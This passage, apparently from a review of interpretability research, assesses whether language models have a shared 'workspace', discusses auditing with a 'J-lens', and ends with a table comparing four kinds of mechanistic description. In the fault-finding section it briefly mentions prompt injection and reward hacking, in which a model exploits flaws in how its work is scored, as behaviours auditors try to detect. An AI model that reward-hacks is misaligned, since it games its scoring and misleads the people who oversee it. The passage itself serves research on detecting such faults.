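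- Removing the companion task's item from the proposed store should bring accuracy on the running total back towards 88%. An equally large change elsewhere should not.

If neither demanding task had interfered, the experiment would have been inconclusive. The load might have been too light, or the model might have used attention to look back at the text whenever it needed a value. The result from Claude somewhat favors a shared store, because it combines a concept with arithmetic, which are arguably different kinds of content. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment also included an easy second task and one with the same kind of content.

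### Finding faults

Jonas and Kording cite a practical standard from Yuri Lazebnik's critique of molecular biology, that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. Some evidence of this kind supports the J-lens. Nanda expects it to help auditors think of explanations for strange behaviour, but not to confirm them. In one case, its output suggested that a model had taken some text for a prompt injection (an attempt to slip instructions into material the model reads), which Nanda would not have thought of on a first reading.

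An automated auditor using the J-lens did moderately better than one using sparse autoencoders in some settings, but much worse at detecting unexpected changes of language and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

These results support the usefulness of the lens more than the claim that models have a workspace. The lens should be just as useful if models merely use a shared format for intermediate results, as Nanda suggests. A fairer test of the architectural claim would give two teams the same faulty model and the same lens readings, but tell only one team which parts are supposed to write to the workspace and read from it. If that team found no more faults than the other, the architectural description would have added nothing to the lens readings.

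### Results for four kinds of description

| Test | Agent programs | Symbolic mechanisms | Modules | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids something | Yes for what the code allows, but not for how the model uses text | Yes. Swapping a role should produce one particular answer | Yes. Damage in one domain should largely spare the others | Partly. Routine tasks should survive a swap, but "broadcast" is vague if there are no modules |
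| Parts found by one property and tested on others | People wrote the parts, so only their use needs testing | Yes. Heads found by copying activations also mattered when ablated | Partly. Neurons found on one task affected related tasks, but nobody has traced their inputs and outputs | Yes. Directions found by their effect on words also carried unspoken steps |
| Selective against controls | Mixed. Some agents did as well with meaningless lessons as with real ones | Yes. Ablating low-scoring heads did little harm | Yes for language, formal and physical reasoning, but not clearly for social reasoning | Mostly, though one kind of decision depended on activity outside the J-space |
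| Beats a named rival | Not always. An irrelevant block of text can explain some gains | Partly. In long lists, a blurred position with two other mechanisms beats an exact pointer | Not settled. The form of the answer may explain some of the grouping | Not settled. A shared format predicts many of the same results |
| Predicts new tasks and models | Weakly. A part's benefit varies with the model and the rest of the program | Partly. The stages recur across model families, but often in different heads for different tasks | Partly. Six large models had similar boundaries between domains | Mixed. Some results carried over to Qwen and others did not |
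| Helps to find faults or build better systems | Yes. Added memories and checks have raised success rates | A little. Copying activations from prompts with more examples raised accuracy | Not yet shown | Some. The lens suggests explanations to auditors, but that doesn't require a workspace |
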